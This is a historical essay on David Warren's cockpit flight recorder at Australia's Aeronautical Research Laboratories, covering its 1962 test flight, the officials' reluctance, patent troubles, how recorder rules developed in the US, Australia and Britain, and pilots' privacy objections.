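The only flight test of the complete system took place in March 1962. The DCA's Fokker Friendship VH-CAV flew from Essendon airport in Melbourne to Avalon, about 50 kilometres away. Fraser told Sear that the team were pleasantly surprised when everything worked the first time, and he describes the recovery of the voice and data as completely successful.

Fraser dates the flight to 23 March. Museums Victoria gives 15 March in its record of the recorder and 23 March in its record of the electronics unit. Sear prefers the 15th because of a memorandum written on 14 March by ARL's head, Lawrence Coombes. Its title refers to tests on "15/3/62", and its text mentions a flight to Avalon on Thursday. The 15th was a Thursday, while the 23rd was a Friday. The 15th is more likely because a document from the time is better evidence than a recollection, but the memorandum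 only shows what ARL had planned the day before, and the flight could have been postponed by about a week.

The test showed that the recorder could collect speech and readings in a real cockpit and that the ground station could decode them. But it was a single uneventful flight, too short to fill the four hours of wire, so it could not show whether the recorder erased its oldest material correctly.

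Later in 1962 ARL exposed the recording, inside its fireproof enclosure, to an intense fire. Fraser lists survival of such a fire "for an extensive period" as confirmed, but gives no temperature or duration. An airline or regulator would have wanted both figures to compare the box with its competitors.

### Impact and the Canadian housing

Fraser lists survival of an impact as untested, but he and Warren had written in 1998 that the container was crash-proof, and Museums Victoria calls it "impact and fire-proof". The engineers may well have designed it to withstand a crash, but they never dropped it, fired it at a target or crushed it. Fraser does not mention a test in water either, although two of the Comets had come down in the sea.

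Warren had thought about impact. In February 1957 he went to see a crash recorder designed by Robert Orgill, an electrical engineer from Western Australia. It was a fireproof ball with foam stubs spread evenly over its surface. Warren thought the ball was an excellent idea, but noted that nobody had explained how it would pick up speech or demonstrated a way to eject it from the aircraft.

The National Research Council of Canada had an ejectable housing, a foam plastic aerofoil with a radio beacon inside. The aircraft would release it just before a crash, for example when it went into a steep dive that the crew could not control. The aerofoil would then tumble through the air, which slowed its fall, and the beacon would guide searchers to it. In 1958 the Canadians suggested to Warren that it could carry his recorder. By August 1962 ARL had made the wire spools detachable so that they would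 fit, and a combined model was on display at the International Trade Fair in Melbourne in early 1963.

Fraser writes that nobody tested a deployable version, but Sear found a letter that contradicts him. In October 1964 H. T. Stevinson of the Canadian council wrote to Warren that examination of the ARL recorder after a test "showed no damage". The recorder could evidently survive landing inside a block of foam that had already lost most of its speed. A recorder bolted into the tail would hit the ground as fast as the aircraft did, and ARL had no results for that kind of impact.

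## Why the proposal found so little support, 1954–1960

The recorder flew in March 1962, almost eight years after the memorandum that proposed it. In the first year, Warren got almost no response. He and his supervisor, Tom Keeble, sent the memorandum to de Havilland's agents in Melbourne, the British Ministry of Transport, the International Civil Aviation Organization (the UN agency for air travel) and a few laboratories. Sear reports that weeks passed without a comment or query. Keeble then sent a second version to all the Australian airlines, the DCA, the American civil aviation authorities and the Guggenheim Safety Foundation. Months later they had still heard nothing.

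Warren told the NZ Herald that his boss attributed the lack of support to Australia's safety record. His boss said the record was the world's best, with no crash in a decade, so offering the recorder there was like selling ice cream in the Arctic. The decade was an exaggeration in 1954, because an airliner had crashed in Western Australia in June 1950, killing all 29 people aboard. But the safety record was good, and it is the only explanation that nearly everybody involved later gave.

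### Inside the laboratory

Bruce Kennedy, Warren's first superintendent, had told him to leave the idea to the instruments group, which forgot about it. Neither Kennedy nor the group seems to have objected to the recorder. Bill Schofield, who later directed the laboratory, told Sear that managers in the 1950s spent their whole careers in one division and came to treat the divisions as rival fiefdoms. The National Museum of Australia says only that the instruments section was overstretched.

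Some of the early delay was also Warren and Keeble's own choice. They did not apply to the laboratory's chief, Lawrence Coombes, for support, because a formal refusal would have put Warren in serious trouble if anybody caught him still working on the recorder. In February 1957 Warren wrote to the acting chief and asked for either a prototype or a reason to abandon the idea. He wrote that he could accept criticism, but "only apathy is demoralising". When Coombes saw Mirfield's machine at the beginning of 1958, he was reportedly delighted.

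### The council of 1955

The first body known to have discussed the proposal was the Commonwealth Advisory Aeronautical Research Council, which met in Australia in November and December 1955. Its members agreed to take no action "in view of the practical difficulties of this subject". Most of the minutes are lost, so it is unclear which difficulties they meant. Warren said in 1985 that every new idea has practical difficulties and that this reasoning could have stopped any step of human progress.

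John Bibo, the Ansett airline's technical services manager, was at the meeting. In 2001 he defended the decision, telling Sear that the council's real worry was metal fatigue. The DCA, the airlines and ARL were all working hard to predict which parts would fail, and a voice recorder would not pick up failures of that kind. He described Warren's device as "just one more idea that somebody had thrown up" and "a solution looking for a problem".

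Bibo had a point about fatigue, as the Elba crash shows. The council also had only a paper to go on, and Warren had not yet made an intelligible recording in a cockpit. But Bibo could not see the problem that had prompted the memorandum. Three Comets had broken up in the air, and Australians were waiting for the Comet to start flying to Australia.

Bibo gave two other reasons, neither of them about the recorder's merits. People in the industry saw ARL's staff as boffins and doubted they would produce anything commercial. The airlines also "had enough on their plate" and did not want more equipment. This is the best evidence for the claim that the airlines were hostile, but it describes a lack of interest.

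### The regulator's letter of 4 July 1958

By 1958 ARL had a working machine, and American regulators were about to require recorders in aircraft flying above 25,000 feet. ARL received the American proposal on 12 June. The next day H. A. Wills, acting for Coombes, asked the DCA in a letter to reassess the value of the project. Peter Langford, head of the DCA's airworthiness branch, replied on 4 July.

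In paragraph 15 of his letter, he wrote that Warren's instrument had a "fundamentally different purpose" from the recorders the Americans wanted and so had "little immediate use in civil aircraft". Almost every later article about the recorder quotes this sentence as proof that the officials were short-sighted, but the wording has changed. Warren and Fraser's *The Black Box* gives the phrase as "little immediate direct use", and the BBC's *This little-known inventor has probably saved your life* gives it as "no immediate significance".

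In paragraph 16, which is rarely quoted, Langford wrote that the DCA would like to see the instrument developed to the prototype stage, fitted to an aircraft and properly evaluated. He thought it could be useful for recording crashes during dangerous test flights and in the early service of new types. The DCA would arrange trials if ARL produced a version fit to install, but it could not contribute money because it was spending heavily on fatigue research.

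The two paragraphs together are cautious rather than dismissive. Warren himself had written in 1954 that the recorder would be especially useful in aircraft types at an early stage of development, which is close to the use Langford proposed. The remark about a different purpose is harder to defend, because the American rule required five readings and Warren's machine already had eight instrument channels. But its readings were accurate only to about 5 percent, and the rule did not require a recording of speech.

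The offer of trials was also consistent with the DCA's earlier conduct. The DCA had already arranged the flights for Warren's microphone tests, and it had helped a competitor, Robert Orgill, the Western Australian engineer with the fireproof ball. According to Thomas (2023), in *Who Really Invented The Black Box?*, it invited Orgill to test his device in a DC-3 in November 1956, but he cancelled on the morning of the test because of "a severe attack of nerves". After three months of persuasion, the DCA provided another aircraft.

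### Langford's argument

Langford explained his department's position to Sear by email in 2001, with some irritation. He made three points:

- The DCA's job was safety, and an aircraft was no less likely to crash because it carried a recorder.
- It was up to ARL to get a recorder into a form that a manufacturer could produce, and then to submit it for approval.
- The DCA could not make equipment compulsory until airlines had a way to comply. It had done so once before, the equipment had failed, and reversing the decision had cost the airlines a great deal.

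The first point is true of the aircraft carrying the recorder, but investigators want the recording to prevent later accidents. The DCA employed Australia's accident investigators, so it had more use for such a recording than almost anyone else in the country.

The third point is stronger, because American regulators also had to withdraw their recorder rules in the 1940s. But if every regulator waits for a product, manufacturers have no reason to make one. eMelbourne, an online encyclopedia of Melbourne, reports that local manufacturers were reluctant to develop a device that the aviation authorities had not approved. Warren complained in 1960 that the electronics firm Rola had turned the project down because the DCA did not require the device.

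A regulator can avoid this problem by announcing a requirement that takes effect later, as the DCA did in March 1961 with a deadline of January 1963. The voice recorders that the airlines then bought failed so often that the DCA had to postpone the deadline beyond November 1966. Langford's caution was therefore reasonable, but it does not explain why the DCA could not have announced a date in 1958.

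### The air force

Warren also approached the Royal Australian Air Force, which was losing Sabre fighters with "disturbing frequency" and planned to replace them with Mirages. He offered to make a small recorder that would show what had gone wrong in a crash. W. B. Kennedy, scientific adviser to the Chief of the Air Staff, refused in about the second week of July 1958. (Sear does not say whether he was the Bruce Kennedy who had been Warren's superintendent.)

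Kennedy's letter is famous for its joke that the recorder "would yield more expletives than explanations". He also argued that however small the recorder was, the reward for installing it would be smaller, even if it solved most otherwise unexplained accidents. The air force regarded the loss of aircraft as "an accepted risk with a predictable cost". Warren commented that presumably the same applied to the pilots.

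Kennedy's argument did not depend on the joke, because he assumed that the recorder would work and still thought it not worth fitting. But the joke had some basis. Warren's proposal relied on pilots complaining or shouting to their co-pilots. The Sabre had only one seat, so a pilot in trouble might say something on the radio but had no co-pilot to talk to.

### Hardingham's visit and the trip abroad

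In the popular version of the story, an Englishman, Robert Hardingham, rescues the project after all these refusals. Hardingham was secretary of Britain's Air Registration Board, whose chairman had vouched for the modified Comets weeks before one of them was lost near Naples. Faulkner and Schofield (2014), in *Black box adoption by the air industry nearly didn't happen*, write that Coombes took his visitor to see Warren to fill a gap in the schedule. Warren, who was working through his lunch hour, remembered Hardingham calling the recorder "a damn good idea" and telling Coombes to put him on the next courier flight to London.

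Sear dates this visit to June 1958, before both July letters. ARL already had the support of a senior British official when Langford and Kennedy wrote. Warren left for England about a month after they replied.

Warren presented the recorder to the Aeronautical Research Council in London on 8 August. At a lecture on 27 August, E. Newton of the Accident Investigation Branch called it a "black box", the earliest recorded use of the name for this device. The BBC interviewed Warren in September, and four aircraft manufacturers took notice. Three electronics companies, EMI, Epsilon and Ultra, were interested in developing the recorder if they got exclusive rights. Ultra dropped out in November because it saw no market for the recorder as it stood.

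Museums Victoria calls this "a hero's welcome", which may be a fair description of the audiences' response, but it did not lead to orders. In January 1960 British officials set a requirement for flight data recorders to be in service by the end of 1961. Two weeks later, a minister told Parliament that the Ministry of Aviation was "investigating" accident recorders (Hansard, 1960). In December he said in another written answer in Hansard that it would issue tenders shortly. Recorders became compulsory in Britain only on 1 July 1965, and then only for larger aircraft that first flew after that date (Hansard, 1966). The rule came seven years after Warren's device impressed the British, and it covered instrument readings, which other people had already invented a way to record, but not speech.

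Warren stopped first in Canada, where the National Research Council suggested its ejectable housing for his recorder. He reached the United States on 6 October and examined a recorder made by Lockheed. Coombes later passed on the opinion that the Lockheed recorder was large, heavy and not crash-proof, and that its record had to be read with a microscope. Warren found that Pan American was unhappy with it too.

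American officials still declined the Australian embassy's invitation to a demonstration of Warren's recorder, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group. Warren wrote in his report that the Americans had clearly stated they "were not interested in anything invented outside the USA". This is his summary, and no American account of the visit survives in the files that Sear used. Officials had little reason to look for another recorder, because the American rule required five readings but not speech, and an American company was already making a recorder for it. National pride may also have played a part.

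### EMI's withdrawal

The recorder seemed to have found a manufacturer in November 1958, when EMI's division at Salisbury, South Australia, offered to make it. Coombes liked the offer because EMI knew about recording and telemetry, held the British licence for the Minifon, and would build the device in Australia. He transferred the project to EMI in December, and the company planned to patent the recorder in England and make it in Sydney.

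EMI gave up the project in June 1959. R. B. Reynolds, who had made the offer, explained apologetically that he had visited the English head office and inadvertently drawn its financial experts' attention to it. The airborne electronics were complete and seemed to work, but the mechanical design needed far more work than EMI had expected, and costs looked likely to equal or exceed the profits. Warren recalled that EMI handed everything back free of charge.

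The Tasmanian Aviation Historical Society's *David Warren* (2022) gives a different reason, that EMI's staff were too busy supporting the Woomera rocket range. Reynolds's letters are better evidence because he wrote them at the time. Both reasons could be true, since a project is more expensive when its engineers are needed elsewhere.

The profit forecast depended on who would buy the recorder. Faulkner and Schofield mention a commercial opinion from the time that the world market was about six a year, on the assumption that only experimental aircraft on proving flights would carry one. Langford had recommended almost the same use in his letter. If EMI's accountants believed anything similar, they were right to stop. The sales forecast proved far too low, but only because governments made recorders compulsory. In September 1961, six months after the Australian announcement, two Australian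 airlines jointly ordered 70 recorders from an American company.

After EMI left, the project nearly ended. In October 1959 an official of the Department of Supply, which ran ARL, told the British that the laboratory was "not following up the project any further". In February 1960 Coombes asked EMI to make a single electronics unit on contract. The man who had dealt with the recorder had left, and EMI suggested that Coombes try the Postmaster-General's Department instead.

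### The failed patent

A patent might have made the recorder more attractive to a manufacturer. Warren had suggested one in March 1954, before he wrote the memorandum, and again in October 1955, when he warned Keeble that describing an unpatented idea in a magazine would hand its value to "some American firm".

ARL did not recommend a patent application until October 1958. That was too late, because a patent requires an invention to be new and ARL had been telling people about this one for four years. The government's patent attorney pointed in particular to the official report that Warren had presented in London that August. ARL tried again in 1962 with the improved machine, but the attorneys advised that a patent could protect only particular circuits and mechanical arrangements, at "considerable" expense. Faulkner and Schofield say instead that the government declined to spend £2,000 because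 it saw little commercial justification. Cost may have been a factor in 1962, but Sear found a department memorandum of March 1963 that gives prior disclosure as the reason for the 1958 failure.

The laboratory had publicised the idea because nobody was interested in it, and the publicity made it impossible to protect. This mattered in 1963, when the British firm Davall offered £5,000 and a royalty of 7.5 percent on each recorder for an exclusive licence. The Department of Supply would grant only the British rights. The story goes that Davall announced it would proceed anyway and dared the Australians to sue. The Australian government eventually received £1,000.

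Sear calls the lack of a patent the main reason Australia never made money from the recorder. Orgill's case suggests that a patent might not have been enough. According to Thomas, the researcher Peter Hobbins found that Orgill applied for an American patent in October 1956 and received it in January 1963. Orgill died penniless the following year.

### How much the officials were to blame

The popular account began with a 1985 article by Geoff Maslen in the Melbourne newspaper The Age, headed "Australian genius lost out to bureaucratic myopia". Later writers repeated its verdict, and Faulkner and Schofield still described "unbelievable resistance" in 2014. Much of this impression of resistance comes from listing the refusals together. Warren and Fraser, in *The Black Box*, list four as though they were all responses to a machine that had passed its flight test. But the council made its decision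 in 1955, two years before the machine existed, and the earliest objections from the pilots' union that Sear cites date from December 1960.

Sear blames the way the government divided responsibility. ARL had money for research and the DCA had money for regulating safety, but neither had a budget for turning a laboratory device into a product, and each waited for the other. He concludes that Warren's difficulties were "clearly systemic rather than personal".

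His evidence has limits. He relies heavily on interviews from 2001 with people late in life, and Langford was defending a decision that newspapers had mocked for sixteen years. The surviving documents come from a file that Warren and Fraser compiled, so there is little to show what DCA officials said among themselves. Memories on Warren's side are no more reliable. Warren told Thomas in 1998 that he did not know Orgill had demonstrated a recorder in Melbourne in 1957, but Warren's own notes on the demonstration survive, along with a photograph of him with Orgill.

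Sear sides with the DCA against the laboratory, although his grandfather was on the ARL team. His best evidence is Langford's letter, which does not depend on anyone's memory. Warren himself came close to agreeing with Sear. He told a radio interviewer in 2001 that he did not blame the DCA, because "if something hasn't happened for 10 years" it is reasonable not to worry about it.

Divided responsibility explains the lack of support much better for the years after 1957 than for the years before. Until Mirfield built his machine, there was no device to hand over, and the proposal failed mainly because few people in Australia thought they needed a recorder. From 1958 on, ARL, the DCA and the manufacturers could each give a sensible reason for waiting.

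They were still doing so in November 1960, during the inquiry into the loss of an airliner at Mackay, in Queensland. The DCA's barrister told the inquiry that his department had been working on a recorder since 1955. Warren was furious and wrote to Coombes that hardly anyone had ever worked on it, because no authority had provided money or stated a requirement. Coombes then wrote to the DCA's director-general, D. G. Anderson, that ARL should be developing the recorder if it had real value and should abandon it if it did not. Anderson replied in January 1961 that the DCA would co-operate in every way possible, but that responsibility for development "must rest with your organisation".

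## How recorders became compulsory, 1941–1972

Langford's argument that a regulator should not require equipment before airlines can buy it had a precedent in the United States, where the authorities ordered recorders twice in the 1940s and withdrew the order both times. According to *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006), a history from the US accident investigation agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the safety rules for American airlines, issued the first order after a series of crashes. The order took effect on 1 April 1941 and applied only to certain airlines. The Board postponed the compliance date three times and withdrew the rule on 9 June 1944.

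Accounts differ a little on the reason. Grossi writes that wartime shortages delayed development and no suitable device was available. According to aiREFORM's *This Day in FAA History*, which reproduces the regulator's chronology, airlines had recorders but lacked the materials to maintain them. The Board itself gave the maintenance explanation in 1957, so it is probably the better one.

The Civil Aeronautics Board (1947) adopted a second, more ambitious rule in September of that year. It required every aircraft in scheduled service to record its altitude and vertical acceleration after 30 June 1948. The record had to advance at least two inches an hour, so a minute of flight could occupy less than a millimetre. The recorder had to be protected from jarring and fire and placed behind the rearmost bulkhead.

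In March 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board exempted aircraft under 10,000 pounds. On 30 June, the day before the rule was due to take effect, it withdrew the whole requirement. The Board's *Flight Recorders for Scheduled Air Carrier Operation* (1948) explained that there were not enough recorders to buy and that nobody knew how dependable the available ones were. The Board wanted some experience with them in service before requiring them.

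### The American rule of 1957

By November 1955 the Board had heard that a suitable instrument existed. A crash-protected foil recorder had come on the market in 1953. The Board proposed two versions of a new rule, one for all large airliners and one only for those designed to fly above 25,000 feet. The comments were not much help in choosing, because people either wanted recorders generally or did not want them.

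The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Flight Recorders* (1957) sets out the arguments for and against requiring recorders. Supporters thought recorders might have been of some value in about 25 percent of the accidents the Board's analysts had studied. They also expected the records to improve daily operations, and said the existing recorder would run for months without calibration. Opponents thought the benefit to investigations was highly exaggerated. They put the cost to the scheduled airlines at about $9 million over five years, and argued that after two failed rules, the Board should ask for better evidence of reliability before trying a third.

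The Board found the recorder reliable enough but agreed that it would cost too much relative to the price and earnings of the smaller airliners, and engineers already knew how those types behaved. Aircraft built to fly above 25,000 feet were more expensive and carried more passengers, and there was little civil experience of the speeds and cabin pressures involved. This description fits the Comet, though the Board did not mention it. A similar British rule in 1952 would have put a recorder on every Comet in service.

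After 15 July 1958, aircraft approved to fly that high and weighing more than 12,500 pounds had to record time, airspeed, altitude, vertical acceleration and heading. If the recorder failed, the aircraft could continue to the next stop where mechanics could repair or replace it, so a faulty recorder would not strand passengers.

Most of the practical problems appeared after the rule took effect. The Board had not specified how long airlines should keep the records. The Federal Aviation Agency, which had by then taken over the safety rules, set out to correct this in *Retention of Flight Recorder Tapes* (1959). By 1960 airlines had to keep the records for at least 60 days.

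The records were also hard to read. The foil typically moved six inches an hour, or a tenth of an inch a minute, and Grossi notes that a whole accident sequence often fell within that tenth of an inch. Investigators measured the scratches under a microscope and converted them into speeds and heights, which took a good deal of interpretation.

The technical standard required a recorder to survive a shock of 100 g (a hundred times the acceleration of gravity) and 30 minutes in a flame at 1,100°C. It allowed airlines to mount the recorder anywhere in the aircraft, and most early ones went near the cockpit or in the main wheel well. The withdrawn 1947 rule had required the recorder to be in the tail.

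### The extension of 1960

In March 1960 the Federal Aviation Agency proposed requiring recorders on all large aircraft with turbine engines, regardless of the altitude they flew at. Jets already had them, so the change mainly affected turboprops, whose turbines drive propellers. According to the agency's *Installation of Flight Recorders on Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (1960), turboprops also flew fast and often met similar atmospheric forces. One commenter asked for an exemption for turbine aircraft under 35,000 pounds, but the agency refused.

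The agency did postpone the deadline from 1 September to 1 November, after manufacturers said they could not deliver enough recorders in time and that newer models able to record more quantities would be ready within months. It also offered extensions to May 1961, for which an airline had to apply in writing, show why it could not comply, and describe what it was doing to finish the work. This delay was more useful than the withdrawals of the 1940s because the obligation stayed in place while manufacturers caught up.

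### American voice recorders, 1960–1964

None of these rules covered speech. On the Board's recommendation, the agency studied voice recording in 1960 and found it feasible despite cockpit noise. The study proposed recording the crew on separate channels and keeping the last 30 minutes, a length that regulators extended much later. The agency proposed a voice recorder rule in December 1963 and issued it in June 1964.

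The Federal Aviation Agency's *Installation of Cockpit Voice Recorders in Large Airplanes* (1964) gives reasons close to those Warren gave ten years earlier. A data recorder describes the aircraft, but investigators also need to know what the crew noticed and what they did about it.

The Air Transport Association, which represented the airlines, wanted the money spent on better data recorders instead of voice recorders. It warned that recorded speech could mislead, since a pilot might say he could not see the approach lights, then see them a moment later and say nothing. The agency conceded that fragments of speech might sometimes mislead but expected the recordings to help in most cases. It exempted twin-engined piston aircraft because they had a proven record, a short remaining life and cockpits so noisy that a recording might be of limited use.

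By this time, the Board had looked at 15 accidents with severe damage and found that the data recorder had broken open in 13. There was fire in eight of them. All 15 recorders had been in the radio rack, the wheel well or the centre section of the aircraft. Voice recorders used magnetic tape, which had to stay below 250°F (about 120°C) and so was more vulnerable than foil once the case split.

One manufacturer recommended much tougher tests, including a shock of 1,000 g for half a millisecond instead of 100 g for 11 milliseconds, and a crushing load of 4,000 pounds for five minutes. It asked for six more months to develop a recorder that could pass. The agency kept the existing tests because it thought proving a new standard might delay installation by more than a year. It also required airlines to mount the voice recorder as far aft as practicable.

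Mounting the recorder in the rear was a reasonable choice because investigators had generally found that part of an aircraft less damaged than the front, although the agency admitted that it had no statistics comparing the two positions. A shock of 100 g for 11 milliseconds is at most equivalent to a sudden stop from about 40 kilometres an hour. Airliners hit the ground much faster than that, so a recorder that met the standard could survive only if the structure in front of it crumpled and absorbed most of the blow.

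The agency later raised the shock test for data recorders to 1,000 g, added tests for crushing, penetration and immersion in aircraft fluids, and moved those recorders aft as well. The standard had always allowed a recorder that ejected itself, like the Canadian housing that ARL had tried, but no airline fitted one.

The agency based the deadlines on a single airline's estimate. The airline, which had 105 turbine aircraft, calculated that the proposed date would force it to ground 31 of them outside normal maintenance, and that the lost revenue would be about twice the cost of installing the recorders. It could finish 70 percent of the work in 15 months. The agency extrapolated this to 22 months for a whole fleet and added two months for designing the aft installation. Turbine aircraft had until 1 July 1966, and large pressurized aircraft with four piston engines had until 1 January 1967.

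The agency also rejected a suggestion to align the two recorders' clocks. It reasoned that investigators could match the recordings using the sound of the impact and the jolt on the data trace, which works if both recorders are still running at impact.

### The crash at Mackay

Australia did not require flight recorders in 1960, when it lost an airliner in a crash that nobody could explain. On 10 June a Fokker Friendship of Trans Australia Airlines (TAA) left Brisbane at 17:11 for Mackay, on the Queensland coast. The first two legs, to Maryborough and Rockhampton, were uneventful, according to Fokker News' *The 'Abel Tasman' crash, 65 years ago*. The aircraft then crashed into the sea off Mackay, killing all 29 people aboard, including nine schoolboys.

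A board of inquiry under Justice John Spicer sat for 13 days in Brisbane from 4 October. According to Sear, it could not determine whether the pilot had relied too much on what he could see outside, the instruments had been wrong, or there had been a sudden emergency. Spicer called the accident "well nigh inexplicable". TAA's director of engineering suspected that fumes from a bottle found in the wreckage had filled the cockpit, and thought one of the boys might have brought it forward. The pilots' federation suggested that water in an altimeter had caused an error of about 1,000 feet, the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Mackay Air Crash* (1960). The federation asked for two altimeters working on different principles.

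This accident made a stronger case for a recorder than any of the three Comet break-ups. If there had been fumes in the cockpit, the crew would almost certainly have said so. If they had instead been calmly reading out heights as they descended into the sea, investigators would have had good reason to look at the altimeter. A height trace could have confirmed an altimeter error, provided the recorder did not get its pressure from the same faulty source.

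Some later accounts sympathetic to Warren say that Spicer ordered all Australian airliners to carry voice recorders. The regional press article *Remembering the Friendship crash* says that he recommended voice and data recorders. Sear describes it as both an order and a recommendation, but the text he quotes recommends only "continued research to develop a flight recorder". The inquiry's job was to advise, and the minister for civil aviation, Shane Paltridge, made the decision. He accepted the recommendation and went further. In March 1961 the government announced that airliners must have recorders by January 1963.

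The requirement covered speech as well as readings, and the recorder had to be able to erase the crew's conversation after a successful flight, as Warren had proposed in 1954. As in America, the rule applied only to turbine aircraft. Gerry Rundle, who ran ARL's instruments group, found this strange because ARL had designed its recorder for small aircraft as well.

### Why the airlines bought American

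In September 1961, TAA and its competitor Ansett-ANA ordered recorders from United Data Control (UDC), whose data recorder cost £2,500 and voice recorder £1,750. Ansett-ANA's subsidiary, the National Instrument Company, was UDC's agent in Australia. TAA had been interested in a different recorder but agreed that having the same type throughout the country had considerable advantages.

A commercial link of this kind may not be the whole explanation. Only five months earlier, the National Instrument Company had offered to contribute to the ARL recorder. At a meeting the DCA held on 24 April 1961, several airlines, particularly Ansett-ANA, were interested in waiting to see how the ARL recorder compared on cost and weight. D. G. Anderson, the DCA's director-general, discouraged them. He did not expect the ARL recorder to be in commercial production in time, and he would not extend the deadline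 again.

Anderson was right about production. The complete machine did not fly until March 1962. In May 1963, four months after the original deadline, ARL was still preparing to show manufacturers a pre-production prototype.

The specification was also an obstacle, because the DCA originally insisted on a separate voice channel for each of four microphones, which ruled out ARL's single wire. Langford said in 2001 that the airlines "were at liberty" to buy ARL recorders, which Sear rightly finds incomplete. The DCA's demand was not unusual, though, since the American rule of 1964 also required four separate channels, partly because it was difficult to combine several cockpit microphones on one.

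Tom Keeble, Warren's old supervisor, said in a 1981 lecture that the DCA itself had placed an order with an American firm, and later writers repeated the claim. Langford denied it, and newspaper reports from September 1961 support him. Warren had said in 1963 that the DCA "preferred to ask an American firm", which a typist turned into a claim that the Americans were developing ARL's own recorder. The error alarmed Warren, but his original remark also gave the DCA a larger role than the evidence supports.

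### Postponement and the crash near Winton

UDC's voice recorder used tape, which was difficult to protect from fire, and this delayed the recorder's development. The recorders the airlines did receive had "an extremely high failure rate", a phrase Sear quotes from a 1966 newspaper without giving a number. The DCA postponed the voice requirement to beyond November 1966, almost four years after the original date.

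On 22 September 1966 an Ansett-ANA Viscount crashed near Winton, Queensland, killing all 24 people aboard. The aircraft had no voice recorder. Spicer, who chaired this inquiry too, called the performance of the airlines' recorders "not wholly satisfactory" and urged that every effort be made to obtain better ones.

Sear calls Australia the first country to make voice recorders compulsory. Australia did announce its requirement first, in 1961, but by the time of the Winton crash the American deadline for turbine aircraft had passed and the Australian one had not. American jets may well have carried voice recorders before aircraft in Australia, where the idea originated.

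The inquiry briefly reopened the question of wire recorders. At an informal meeting in October 1967, Langford said that foil recorders had proven reliable and that there was less experience with wire, and he saw little incentive for airlines to change. His argument was about data recorders, but the failures that had worried Spicer included voice recorders. In December the head of ARL told Warren's team that its role was complete.

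### Britain, the "Red Egg" and Staines

By then British airliners were carrying recorders developed from the ARL machine. Davall, the firm that had sought the licence, worked with Warren and an ARL colleague for about six weeks in the summer of 1963. It then lost a British European Airways (BEA) contract to the electronics company Plessey, whose computer decoders looked easier to improve. The two firms combined their work, and a Plessey-Davall wire recorder for instrument readings was ready in February 1965, five months before the British rule took effect for new large aircraft.

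In October 1965 an airliner crashed at London Airport and searchers recovered its Plessey-Davall recorder. Davall advertised the product as "crash proven". In 1967 the company released the Series 1100, nicknamed the "Red Egg". The colour made it easier to find, and the shape was meant to help it bounce free of the wreck and roll away. BOAC and other airlines around the world installed it.

One successful recovery was weak evidence. Grossi judges that British wire recorders were fairly reliable for their time and withstood fire well, but that impact was more of a problem. The wire often snapped into several pieces and tangled, and somebody then had to put the pieces back in order. Warren had chosen wire because it could withstand fire, but his team had not tested it for impact.

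The "Red Egg" recorded instrument readings but not speech. In April 1963 an official of the Air Registration Board told the Australians that voice recording was "fairly certain to be made mandatory in a few years". Britain took about a decade to require it. On 18 June 1972 a BEA Trident crashed at Staines minutes after leaving Heathrow, killing all 118 people aboard. Its data recorders showed that somebody had retracted the droops, the movable front edges of the wings, when the aircraft was flying much too slowly to do without them, and that the crew had then failed to recover from the stall.

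The readings could not show who had moved the lever, or why. The captain had a serious heart condition and might have been in pain, and the two other pilots were inexperienced. A recording of any conversation in the last two minutes would have been valuable, but there was no voice recorder. Britain made voice recorders compulsory on large airliners after the inquiry. In 1954 Warren had described an accident in which the aircraft does something strange and only the crew could explain it. Staines is a much better example of this than the Comet.

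### What made the rules work

| Rule | What prompted it | State of the equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1941 | A series of airline crashes | Simple recorders, hard to maintain in wartime | Withdrawn in 1944 |
| US, 1947 | Second attempt after the war | Too few recorders, reliability unknown | Withdrawn in 1948 |
| US, 1957 | Foil recorder; airliners that would fly higher | One recorder on the market | In force in 1958 |
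| Australia, 1961 | Mackay crash | Voice recorders still in development | Voice requirement postponed beyond November 1966 |
| US, 1964 | Investigators' request and 1960 study | Voice recorders ready for production | Deadlines in 1966 and 1967 |
| Britain, after 1972 | Staines crash | Voice recorders already in use abroad | Compulsory on large airliners |

Crashes created pressure for several of these rules, but whether a rule followed a crash is a poor guide to whether it lasted. The American rules of 1957 and 1964 followed no single disaster. Both came after a regulator decided that someone could supply the equipment, and both gave airlines time to install it. The crash at Mackay led to a rule within nine months, but the voice recorders were not ready in time.

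Regulators should not always wait until a device is proven. The foil recorder of 1957 was good enough to carry but often did not survive a crash. The evidence for moving recorders to the rear of the aircraft and testing them more severely came from crashes of aircraft that the rule required to carry one. Another decade of voluntary trials would have produced fewer such cases. The opponents of 1957 were partly right about the equipment, but the Board learned more by requiring it on a limited class of aircraft than it had by withdrawing the earlier rules.

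From December 1972, American airliners needed digital recorders if the regulator had first approved their designs after September 1969. These recorders added readings such as the aircraft's pitch and roll, the thrust of each engine, and the position of either the pilot's controls or the surfaces they moved. The court at Calcutta had lacked a record of the controls in 1953. The rule covered the Boeing 747 but not the 707, 727, 737, DC-8 or DC-9, even if newly built.

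Airlines could keep using foil recorders in those aircraft until 1989. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders* reviewed a set of accident and incident files from the early 1980s and found that 37 of the foil recorders, or 48 percent, had at least one reading that was malfunctioning before the event.

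## Pilots' objections and the legal limits on using cockpit recordings

Australian pilots began to ask who would listen to cockpit recordings as soon as the government wanted them. In December 1960 newspapers reported that the government would order recorders after the Mackay crash. B. I. Crofts of the Australian Federation of Airline Pilots, then an extremely powerful union, told the newspapers that "we would object if it was ...". Sear found that by 1964 Crofts was also worried about a "Big Brother".

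Popular accounts make the reaction sound more hostile than Crofts's words in 1960, which were conditional. According to a BBC article quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Father of the CVR/FDR*, the union insisted that "no plane would take off in Australia with Big Brother listening". The federation accepted that investigators could use a recording when the crew had not survived, but objected to pilots working beside a device that could supply evidence against them in court.

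### Surveillance, discipline and the courts

The federation's basic complaint was about privacy. It argued that "no other class of person is subjected to continuous electronic eavesdropping" at work. This argument was strong in the 1960s but is weaker now that many employers film their premises and record telephone calls. Morna Kenworthy of the federation told Sear in 2001 that pilots also objected because they were responsible for the recorder but had no control over its use, and did not know what their companies or the courts would do with the information.

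American pilots were particularly worried about being disciplined. On 24 May 1968 their union, the Air Line Pilots Association, petitioned the Federal Aviation Administration to forbid using voice recordings to discipline crews. The following year the agency proposed that data recorders on both existing and new types of large airliner also store readings such as the positions of the pilot's controls. Employers as well as investigators could use these readings to see what the pilot had done.

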